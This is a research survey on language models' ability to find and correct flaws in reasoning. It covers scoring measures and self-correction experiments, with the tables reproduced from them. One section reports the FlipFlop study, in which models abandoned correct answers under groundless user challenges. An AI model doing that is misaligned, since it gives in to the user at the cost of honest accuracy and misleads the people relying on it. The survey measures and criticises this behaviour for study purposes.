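# Evidence on language models' ability to find flaws in written reasoning

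## What finding a flaw means and how it is measured

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. People increasingly use these programs as reviewers. Researchers ask them what is wrong with a draft, software companies use one model to check code that another wrote, and some systems have a model check its own answer before anyone reads it. Researchers have studied such reviewing mostly on mathematics and code, where someone can determine whether an objection is right. This is rarely possible for strategic analysis, such as a memo on what a government or company should do next, and we don't yet know how far results on mathematics carry over to it.

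"Flaw" covers several different things, and a small example helps to keep them apart. Suppose a town official writes this case for a second bridge:

1. The town's bridge carries 12,000 vehicles a day.
2. Its engineers designed it for 10,000.
3. So the bridge carries more traffic than its engineers designed it for.
4. Insurers raise the premium on any bridge that is wearing out. The insurer raised the premium on this bridge last year, so this bridge is wearing out.
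5. So the town should build a second bridge.

Suppose also that the design drawings give 15,000 vehicles, not 10,000. Step 2 is then a false premise. Step 4 contains an invalid inference. The insurer may have raised every premium in the county after a flood, so the conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. Step 5 rests on the unstated assumption that a second bridge is a better use of the money than repairing the first.

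Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but it is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The argument for step 3 is therefore valid but unsound. A reviewer needs the drawings to catch this flaw, but can find the mistake in step 4 from the memo alone.

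A flaw is a false claim, an invalid step, an unsupported assumption or a missing consideration that weakens a piece of reasoning. The bridge memo might also have left out a consideration, such as a ring road that will open next spring and take a third of the traffic. Omissions like this are hard to label because they don't make any sentence in the memo wrong. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test built on mathematical solutions, defines errors similarly broadly. It counts unwarranted assumptions and missing conditions as well as miscalculations and misunderstood concepts.

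A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with a text and why, such as "Step 2 is wrong because the drawings give 15,000, so step 3 fails too." The word "unconvincing" alone hardly counts, because it identifies no specific flaw and gives no reason.

### Five tasks that look like one

A reviewer of the bridge memo could say that it contains an error, locate the error at step 2, explain it by pointing to the figure in the drawings, or repair the memo. The reviewer could also judge someone else's critique, such as an objection that step 1 must be wrong because traffic varies with the season.

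In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) were early to draw most of these distinctions. They trained models on separate tasks: judging whether an answer has flaws (yes or no), writing a critique of it, judging whether a given critique is valid and helpful (yes or no), and writing a better answer. *CriticEval* (2024) calls judging a critique "meta-feedback" and lists it alongside feedback, correction and the comparison of two answers. Anyone who receives a model's list of objections also has to judge critiques when deciding which to act on.

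A reviewer can correctly judge that an argument is flawed without identifying the actual flaw. For example, a reviewer that calls the bridge memo flawed because 12,000 vehicles sounds like a lot has given the right verdict for a bad reason, but would get full marks on a yes-or-no test. Some scoring schemes address this by grading identification separately. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice faulty premises in requests for recommendations, scores locating the cause from 0 to 2, with an automatic 0 if the model detected no problem. *Mis-prompt* (2025) records whether each response tried to identify an error and whether the error it named was the real one.

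Repair is probably the most misleading task if judged by intuition alone, because a better second draft looks like proof that someone found what was wrong with the first, even if no one did.

A successful repair doesn't prove that the reviewer found the flaw. The official could throw the memo away and write a sound one from scratch without noticing the error in step 2. Saunders and colleagues account for this by distinguishing refinement based on a critique from "direct refinement", which uses none. A failed repair is also ambiguous, because a reviewer can see a flaw without knowing how to fix it. In *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test for false or unsupported statements in model output, Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn that a single score can mix up locating an error, classifying it and correcting it.

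### Where the error is

Scoring whether a reviewer has located a flaw requires a rule for which step counts as wrong, because one error can make later steps false. Step 3 of the bridge memo is false, but it follows correctly from the earlier steps, so people could disagree about whether it counts as an error. Zheng and colleagues avoid this dispute by asking only for the earliest wrong step. Given a solution with steps numbered from 0 to n − 1, the reviewer must return the number of the first erroneous step, or −1 if every step is correct. This is first-error location, and the right answer for the bridge memo is the official's step 2.

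This rule is simple, but it ignores every flaw after the first. If the first flaw is in step 2, a reviewer that names that step gets full marks even if it misses the bad inference in step 4 and the hidden assumption in step 5. This may not matter much in a mathematical proof, where one wrong step usually invalidates the rest. But a policy memo more often rests on several partly independent arguments, so its first flaw may be its least important.

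Annotators of running prose can also disagree about where an error begins and ends. One may mark only the figure "10,000", while another marks the whole sentence. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether errors are marked in the answer key by character, word, name or sentence. They conclude that scores from tests with different units are not directly comparable, even when the tests are presented as measuring the same thing.

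### Hits, misses and false alarms

Most of the numbers in this field come from four counts. A reviewer can flag a flawed claim (a true positive, TP), miss a flawed claim (a false negative, FN), flag a sound claim (a false positive, FP, or false alarm) or leave a sound claim alone (a true negative, TN). From these:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real flaws that the reviewer flags. Medical writers call it sensitivity.
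- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of sound claims that it leaves unflagged.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its flags that point to real flaws.
- Balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2, where guessing gives 0.5.

The same measures work with whole texts in place of claims, and a reader should check which unit a study counts.

If a reviewer with recall 0.7 and specificity 0.9 checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 are flawed, it flags 35 of the flawed claims and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 35 of its 130 flags are correct, so its precision is about 27%. If half of the 1,000 claims are flawed instead, it raises 350 correct flags and 50 false alarms, and its precision is 87.5%, although its recall and specificity are the same.

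| Reviewer | Flawed claims in 1,000 | True flags | False alarms | Recall | Specificity | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 50 | 35 | 95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 27% | 0.80 |
| The same reviewer | 500 | 350 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 87.5% | 0.80 |
| Flags every claim | 50 | 50 | 950 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5% | 0.50 |
| A more cautious reviewer | 50 | 25 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 57% | 0.74 |

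A reviewer that flags everything is useless, because it has perfect recall but zero specificity. Recall is therefore almost meaningless on its own, and a study that reports how many planted errors a model caught, but not how many false alarms it raised, is incomplete.

The general formula, with p for the share of claims that are flawed, is

precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

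When p is small, most flags are false alarms. In the example with 50 flawed claims, raising recall to 1.0 would increase precision only to about 34%. To reach 50% precision with recall still at 0.7, specificity would need to rise from 0.90 to about 0.963. For a reviewer of careful work, where most claims are sound, reducing false alarms therefore raises precision more than catching additional flaws does.

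Many tests contain far more flawed material than a careful author's draft would. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. That is sensible for a test, but a reviewer's precision will be higher on such a set than on a careful author's draft. Recall and specificity vary less between sets, but they can also change with the study's design and population, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes for diagnostic tests. For example, a reviewer that catches 70% of arithmetic slips may catch far fewer hidden assumptions.

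In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue for choosing between reviewers by balanced accuracy, because it does not depend on how common flaws are and treats flawed and sound items alike. The argument is strong for their purpose, which is to compare how often different models misbehave. Someone with only an hour to read flags may reasonably care more about the share that are worth reading. The cautious reviewer in the table has the lower balanced accuracy, but more than half of its flags are worth reading.

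Zheng and colleagues use another summary, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions (a) and accuracy on sound ones (b), or 2ab / (a + b). It is zero if a reviewer flags every solution or none. They call it F1, a name that elsewhere usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Free-text critiques are hard to score as simply right or wrong, because one critique may describe the serious flaw correctly, add a false complaint and quibble about wording. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study of code review, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had raters judge separately whether a critique caught a particular known bug, whether it left out any severe problem, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. A nitpick is true but not worth raising, so measured precision depends on whether a study counts nitpicks as correct.

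### Natural and planted errors

To compute recall, a researcher has to know where the flaws are. Researchers can have experts label natural errors, which the text's author made unintentionally, or they can insert planted errors into a sound text. *Mycelium* also describes a middle category, in which researchers set up conditions that make a model likely to err and then record what it does.

Planting errors gives researchers control over which errors they test. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), researchers inserted one error into each of a set of otherwise correct solutions and checked every one by hand, because natural errors are hard to hold constant across the formats they wanted to compare. But a planted error reflects someone's idea of an error. It may be cruder than a natural one or leave visible signs of editing. It may also be harder to find.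 McAleese and colleagues, for example, asked their contractors to insert bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

Data sets of natural errors have a selection problem of their own, because they include only errors that someone has caught. They omit the flaws that every reader missed, which are arguably the ones for which a second reviewer would be most valuable.

### Help from outside, and models that think first

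If the official rereads the bridge memo and revises it without new information, that is like intrinsic self-correction in a model. If a colleague first hands over the design drawings, the official has external feedback, which is information from outside the reviewer. For language models, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) gives the examples of code execution results, search engines, calculators and human comments. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) also counts the opinion of another trained model as external. That stretches the term somewhat, since a second model may share the first one's blind spots in a way that a calculator does not.

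Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, add that the comparison between a model's first and revised answers must be fair. If the model can use a search engine only when it revises, any improvement may come only from search, which it could have used the first time. They also distinguish experiments that use an oracle label, in which researchers use the known correct answer to decide when the model should revise. Nobody has that answer in real use. In answer-blind review, by contrast, the reviewer never sees the correct answer.

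Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Such a model can make a mistake partway through the chain and correct it before the end, without being asked to review its work. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats detecting an error in the chain and correcting it in the final answer as separate abilities. A 2023 result on a model that answered immediately may not hold for a model that first writes several pages of reasoning.

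### What each kind of study can show

All the metrics above require an answer key. Conceptual questions don't have one, because they have no accessible true answer and no agreed method for finding it, so people can only weigh the arguments. Researchers can still ask experts to rate critiques of arguments on these questions. But McAleese and colleagues point out that style sways raters, who may also struggle to check an obscure claim or to notice an important problem that the critique left out.

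| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Self-correction experiment | Whether a model's revised answer beats its first one | Whether a failure lay in finding the flaw or in repairing it |
| Labelled solutions | Recall, specificity and first-error location against a key | Skill with omissions and assumptions that no step contains |
| Long texts | Whether a reviewer finds a flaw among many sound pages | Precision, unless experts check every flag |
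| Trained critic | Whether training improves critiques on a given kind of task | Whether the gain carries over to other fields |
| Field use | Whether people act on the flags, and what false alarms cost them | Recall, since nobody knows which flaws everyone missed |
| Expert rating | Whether experts find a critique valuable when no key exists | Whether the critique is true |

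## Experiments in which a model reviews and revises its own answer

A direct way to test whether a language model can find flaws in its own reasoning is to ask it a question, have it review and revise its answer, and compare accuracy before and after. In 2023 several groups reported that this kind of revision improved answers. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, one model answers, then repeatedly writes feedback on its answer and rewrites it. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, a model writes a note on what went wrong with a failed attempt and reads it before trying again. Kim and colleagues used a loop similar to these and reported gains of about 7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and about 15% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

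In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked why a model would give a wrong answer in the first place if it could find and fix the mistake with no new information. They re-ran these experiments to find out where the gains came from.

### With and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues kept the three-step prompt of the earlier work. They first had the model answer the question, then asked it to review its answer and find problems, and finally asked it to improve the answer based on those problems. They ran at most two rounds of review and revision.

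Kim's and Shinn's groups had used an oracle label, the known correct answer, to end the loop as soon as the model got the question right, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues repeated that procedure, then ran the loop without the label, so the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers. HotpotQA questions each require several facts, and the models had to answer them from memory.

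| Model | Condition | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | First answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Revision with oracle label | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | One round without label | 75.1 | 38.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Two rounds without label | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | First answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4 | Revision with oracle label | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
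| GPT-4 | One round without label | 91.5 | 79.5 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4 | Two rounds without label | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

Without the label, every gain disappeared. GPT-3.5 had the largest loss, on CommonSenseQA, where one round of review halved its accuracy on 1,221 questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards one of them. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K after two rounds.

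A model can correct its answer even when its review misidentifies the error, as one of their examples shows. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of her guests won't come. She invites 16 people, and bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75 as well, which counts the absences twice and gives $18. After its review, it gave the right answer, $24. But in the review it had identified the mistake as the statement that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is given in the problem.

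The instruction to "find problems" also implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4-Turbo a more neutral prompt, saying the answer could be correct or incorrect. The model scored 91.5% on GSM8K before review, 88.0% after one round and 90.0% after two. When they asked it only to verify the answer and explain, it scored 91.0% after each round. They used 200 questions, so the drop from 91.5% to 91.0% is a difference of one question. For the strongest models of 2023, these results are good evidence that unaided review did not help, but much weaker evidence that it did harm.

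### Gains that came from somewhere else

Reviewing an answer takes extra calls to the model, which could be used in simpler ways. One is self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times independently, without any review, and the most common final answer is chosen. Huang and colleagues compared this with multi-agent debate, in which copies of one model read and criticise each other's answers before answering again. They ran both on the full GSM8K test with a version of GPT-3.5 that scored 76.7% with a single answer.

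| Responses used | Debate between copies | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | not applicable | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate, in which copies of a model criticize each other's answers, scored more than six points higher than a single answer. With nine responses, however, it did worse than counting votes. Huang and colleagues conclude that the copies improved by converging on a common answer, as a vote does, and that the criticism itself had no visible benefit.

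Other gains from revision arose because the first prompt was poor. In one Self-Refine task, the model has to write sentences that use all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The original first prompt didn't clearly say that every concept had to appear, while the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. Revision raised coverage from 44.0% to 67.0% in the original experiment. When Huang and colleagues added an instruction to the first prompt to include every concept, GPT-3.5 reached 81.8% without revision. Adding the self-correction loop to the improved prompt lowered coverage to 75.1%.

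The same doubt applies to some later successes. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024), Liu, Qi and colleagues had a small model, Mistral-7B, revise its answers to questions that invite social stereotypes. Its share of unbiased answers to questions about age rose from 59% to 87%. But the revision prompts stated the goal, for example by telling the model not to rely on stereotypes. The gain may therefore come from the model learning what the user wants, which doesn't require it to notice what was wrong with its first answer. In most of Liu and colleagues' tests, revision did not make models better at recognising the stereotyped group or the more toxic of two responses.

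### The break-even condition

Whether a second pass helps depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision puts right, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. After revision, the right answers consist of the p(1 − h) that survive and the (1 − p)r that the model repairs. Subtracting p gives

change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − ph.

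Revision therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − p)r > ph, which is the same as r/h > p/(1 − p).

When p = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9, so the model must repair wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. Suppose it gets 900 of 1,000 questions right at first, then spoils 4% of its right answers and repairs 30% of its wrong ones. It loses 36 answers and gains 30, ending six worse off. With the same two rates and p = 0.5, it would gain 150 and lose 20. The more accurate the first answers are, the lower the spoiling rate must be relative to the repair rate, for the same reason that most flags on careful work are false alarms.

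GPT-4 had little room to improve on GSM8K because its first answers were right on 191 problems and wrong on only nine. Even if it had corrected all nine, changing ten right answers to wrong ones would have lowered its score.

The condition also explains why self-correction looks so effective in experiments with oracle labels. The label stops the model from revising right answers, which sets h to zero, so any corrected answer raises the score, even if the correction was a lucky guess. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, told five models whether each of their answers to four-option questions was right, without giving the right answer. Two of the models, Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B, then corrected only about 17% of their wrong answers, whereas guessing among the three remaining options would have corrected 33%. They still scored higher than when they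 reviewed their answers without the label, largely because they left their right answers alone.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) states the same equation and reports the counts needed to apply it. The table shows four of Zhang's cases. Its last three columns give the ratio r/h that each model needed, the ratio it achieved, and the change in accuracy in percentage points. BoolQ is a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

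| Model and test | p | r | h | r/h needed | r/h achieved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 8.4 | 6.4 | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 6.1 | 14.5 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 3.9 | 11.5 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 0.2 | 1.8 | +25.5 |

Llama-3.1-70B corrected a much larger share of its errors than Olmo did, but its accuracy fell because it also changed more right answers to wrong ones. The small Llama model gained the most, even though it changed nearly a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones, because it had so few right answers at first. Its first score on grade-school problems was only 17.4%, so low that I suspect something was wrong with the first pass, and I wouldn't take the gain as strong evidence that the model can find errors.

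The condition assumes that the revised answer automatically replaces the first one. A person can lower h by reading the model's objections and rejecting the bad ones, but this takes some of that person's time.

### Challenging a model without new information

In conversation, a model often reviews its answer because the user expresses doubt. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are You Sure?* with the FlipFlop experiment, in which a model answers a classification question, a simulated user challenges the answer, and the model either confirms or changes it. They ran 67,640 conversations across ten models, seven tasks and five challenges. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 points.

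The wording of the challenge made a large difference. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by about 8 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by about 23, as did a claim that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong. The simulated users sent the same challenge whether the answer was right or wrong, so it carried no information about correctness, and the models gave it far too much weight. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user sycophancy. Giving a user's disagreement some weight is reasonable in ordinary life, where it is some evidence of a mistake.

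GPT-4 did not meet the break-even condition. It switched 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, so it was about three times as likely to switch an answer that was wrong. But because about 88% of its first answers were right, that ratio had to be more than 7 for revision to help, and its accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

### Training a model to correct itself

All of these models relied on a prompt alone to review their work. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train models to correct themselves. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6% on a set of mathematics problems at its first attempt and 41.4% at its second. In revising, it changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected less than 10% of its wrong answers.

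Training the model to imitate examples of successful corrections achieved little. In one version, the second attempt scored 1.8 points higher than the first, and when the researchers added examples of right answers that needed no change, the model stopped changing its answers altogether. They also found that a model could learn to correct the mistakes in its training examples without getting better at correcting new mistakes of its own.

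The SCoRe method uses reinforcement learning to reward successful attempts that the model generates itself. In the first stage, training improves the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. This discourages the model from improving only its first attempt and then repeating it. In the second stage, training rewards both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

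Kumar and colleagues report that training improved self-correction on the mathematics problems by 15.6 points. The original model's second attempt scored 11.2 points below its first, so the trained model's second attempt beat its first by about 4.4 points. The gain is modest but real, since the model had no answer key at test time. Training required a program that could check answers, which limits the method to questions for which such a program exists. Zhang cites a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues as further evidence that reinforcement learning can teach models to verify and correct their own work.

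Reasoning models already do some checking before they give a first answer, so asking one to review that answer is asking for a second review, and any remaining errors are ones the first review missed. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, looked for this checking in the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1. During its first answer, the model often wrote "Wait" or "Alternatively" and tried another approach. When they asked it to refine that answer over several turns, its chains of thought became about 70% shorter and such checking largely disappeared. In one example, it concluded that its solution was consistent and needed no changes.

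### Review with and without guidance

RefineBench covers a wider range of questions than most studies of self-revision, with 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including essay questions from the California bar exam and from Korean universities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passes only if another model, GPT-4.1, judges that it meets all of them. Lee and colleagues gave 34 models up to four chances to revise. In the unguided condition, a model had to work out what to improve, and in the guided condition, the researchers told it which requirements its last answer had failed.

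| Model | First answer | Last answer, unguided | Last answer, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |

This large contrast fits other evidence that models can often repair an error once someone has pointed it out. Lee and colleagues infer that the models mainly struggle to identify what to fix. In a further test, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist without saying which requirements it had failed, and its pass rate rose from 29.5% to 75.8%.

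That last result has another explanation, the same one Huang and colleagues gave for Self-Refine's gains. The checklist contains grading criteria that were missing from the first prompt. For most problems, the researchers had built it from a reference answer, so some items may also give away part of the solution. A model that omits a point from an essay may have overlooked it or had no way of knowing the grader required it. RefineBench shows convincingly that unguided revision achieved little on these questions, but the gap between guided and unguided revision overstates how badly the models search for flaws.

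Law was a partial exception. Without guidance, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, while GPT-5 did poorly. This deserves a larger test, because bar exam essays are closer to a policy memo than word problems are, and law makes up only 14% of the benchmark, or about 140 problems.

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, most of them from early 2025, to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of trick questions. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Many new questions would be acceptable, but each must have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and must not copy an existing item.

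Only 23% of the first attempts were valid. The researchers then told each model which items had failed, had it explain the failures and write itself advice, and let it try again. The share of valid items rose to 44%. Because the models revised only the failed items, they could not lower the score by spoiling valid ones. Simply asking for replacements worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, which suggests that much of the gain came from trying again.

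When a retry failed, it broke the same kind of rule as before in 85.4% of cases. Chance alone would have produced a repeat in 74.7% of cases, because a few kinds of failure were so common, so the real excess is about 11 points. The grading is also uncertain, because Weatherhead and colleagues used language models as judges, and these agreed only moderately with human raters. In one repeated failure, the model o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly stated that it wasn't part of the test, and then defended and submitted the same riddle again on its second attempt.

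### Which parts of the 2023 conclusion still hold

Three studies from 2026 test newer models, and their results seem to disagree. Zhang ran 29 open models on three tests. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. The procedure differed between models, so these counts are a rough guide. Zhang also compared five revision prompts on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral prompt lowered it least, and prompts that pushed harder for a change lowered it more.

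Tao and colleagues added a control that most earlier studies lack. They compared a model revising its answer with the same model answering again without seeing its first attempt. On a multiple-choice mathematics task, none of their five main models did significantly better by revising. On a task of guessing a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review, all five did significantly worse. Their results show only one significant gain, a small one for Claude 3.5 on questions about the order of events, although they write that there was none. Two newer models also failed to gain on the mathematics task. GPT-5.2 went from 84.2% to 83.1% and GPT-5-mini from 96.8% to 96.4%. Human annotators improved on all three tasks under the same conditions.

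One weakness of this study is that the prompt presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When the researchers used a neutral prompt for the film ratings, the loss shrank but didn't disappear.

Tao and colleagues also make a general argument that revising cannot reduce a model's uncertainty about the truth, because a model that sees only the question and its own earlier answer has received no new information. The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Someone who checks a long division by multiplying has no new information either, but will still catch mistakes, because the first calculation made imperfect use of the information they already had. A second pass adds computation, and whether that helps depends on whether checking an answer is easier than producing it.

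Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* Their clearest case is the satisfiability problem, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a logical formula is true. Finding values that work can be very hard, but anyone can check them by substituting them into the formula. All five models improved on this problem without outside help. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. All five also improved on a set of difficult reasoning puzzles with open answers, though Gemini gained only 1.4 points.

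Stav and colleagues found that the effect of revision on DeepSeek V3.1 depended heavily on the task. On satisfiability problems, the model corrected about 68% of its wrong answers and changed about 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, those figures were 17% and 63%. Its accuracy on the exam questions still rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, because it began with so few right answers. A model could make that second gain without any ability to find flaws. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with majority voting using the same amount of compute, so they leave open the objection that the extra calls might be more useful elsewhere.

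The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is now out of date as a general claim. Current models can correct some of their own reasoning without help, most reliably when they can test an answer against explicit conditions. The 2023 result has mostly held up for multiple-choice questions that a model already answers well, where revision helps slightly, makes no difference or makes results worse.

Revision seems to help least where there is little to check an answer against. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate the reasoning puzzles by how easy their answers are to verify, and revision helped more on the kinds that were easier to verify. It did little or nothing for film recommendations, which were rated low on both ease of verification and the amount of reasoning required. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue and many clues are defensible, Claude Haiku 4.5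 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its score fell. The other four models improved at the game, so the drop may be specific to Haiku.

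## Experiments that separate finding an error from fixing it

Comparing accuracy before and after revision can't show whether a model missed an error or failed to fix it, so several groups have changed one part of the process at a time. They told the model where its mistake was, used a reliable program to check its answer, or moved the same error from the model's own answer into a user's message.

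### Telling the model where the mistake is

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, built the BIG-Bench Mistake data set from 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model. The solutions cover five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects that people swap, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order. For all but the bracket puzzles, at least three people looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program labelled most of the bracket solutions.

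The researchers then asked five models to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, answering 52.9% correctly with the best of three prompts. GPT-4-Turbo reached 48.3%, and the other three stayed below 25%. These low scores were striking because the puzzles need no expertise. Later tests of this skill use harder mathematics and newer models.

Prompting models to check more closely did not reliably help them find mistakes. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step before judging it, it scored 90.7% on the swapped-objects task but only 10.3% on logical deduction. Across models, prompts that required more output also lowered accuracy on solutions with no mistake. Tyen and colleagues suggest this happens because each extra judgement gives the model another chance to flag a mistake that isn't there.

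In a separate test of repair, PaLM 2 received the true location of its mistake. It kept the steps before the mistake, wrote a different version of the wrong step, and continued from there. As a control, the model also restarted solutions from a randomly chosen step.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers put right, true location | Wrong answers put right, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
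|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

When told where the mistake was, the model corrected 28% of wrong answers on average, up from 14%. This is good evidence that failing to find mistakes was holding the model back. The title's claim that models "can correct them" is too generous, though, since most wrong answers stayed wrong even then.

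The procedure also tests a narrow kind of repair. The researchers gave PaLM 2 the steps before the mistake, had it try again, and discarded any new step identical to the old one. They didn't show it the faulty step or describe what was wrong with it. So the experiment shows that retrying from just before the mistake often succeeds, but not whether the model could have acted on a critique.

Tyen and colleagues also simulated reviewers that found the mistake only some of the time. For most puzzles, once the reviewer was correct about 60–70% of the time, the share of wrong answers corrected exceeded the share of right answers spoiled. GPT-4 found mistakes less reliably than that. Even when the reviewer always gives the correct location, whether correction helps depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. On the swapped-objects puzzles, they calculate that supplying the location would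 raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

### Verdicts and explanations

When a critique helps, either its verdict or its explanation could be responsible. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, separated the two effects using graph colouring, in which the model must colour each point in a network so that no two connected points match. A short program can check any colouring by looking at each connection in turn.

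GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 graph-colouring problems at its first attempt. When it also checked its own colourings and could revise them up to 15 times, it solved only one. It produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the 100 cases, but never accepted one when checking. In 39 of those cases, it objected to a nonexistent clash between two points. The remaining colouring counted as solved only because it came in the last round, which was not followed by a check.

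Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, extended the experiment to three more tasks. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. In Blocksworld, it must plan moves that rearrange a set of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names of the actions and properties disguised. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems that GPT-4 solved under each condition.

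| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks its own attempts | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program says only right or wrong | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program also names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| 15 fresh attempts, program picks | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 fresh attempts, program picks | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
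| Majority vote of 15 attempts | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

On three of the tasks, almost all the gain came from the program's verdict. Naming the error added nothing noticeable, and GPT-4 did about as well when it answered the same question repeatedly and the program picked out a correct answer. Without the program, taking a majority vote over the repeated answers barely helped.

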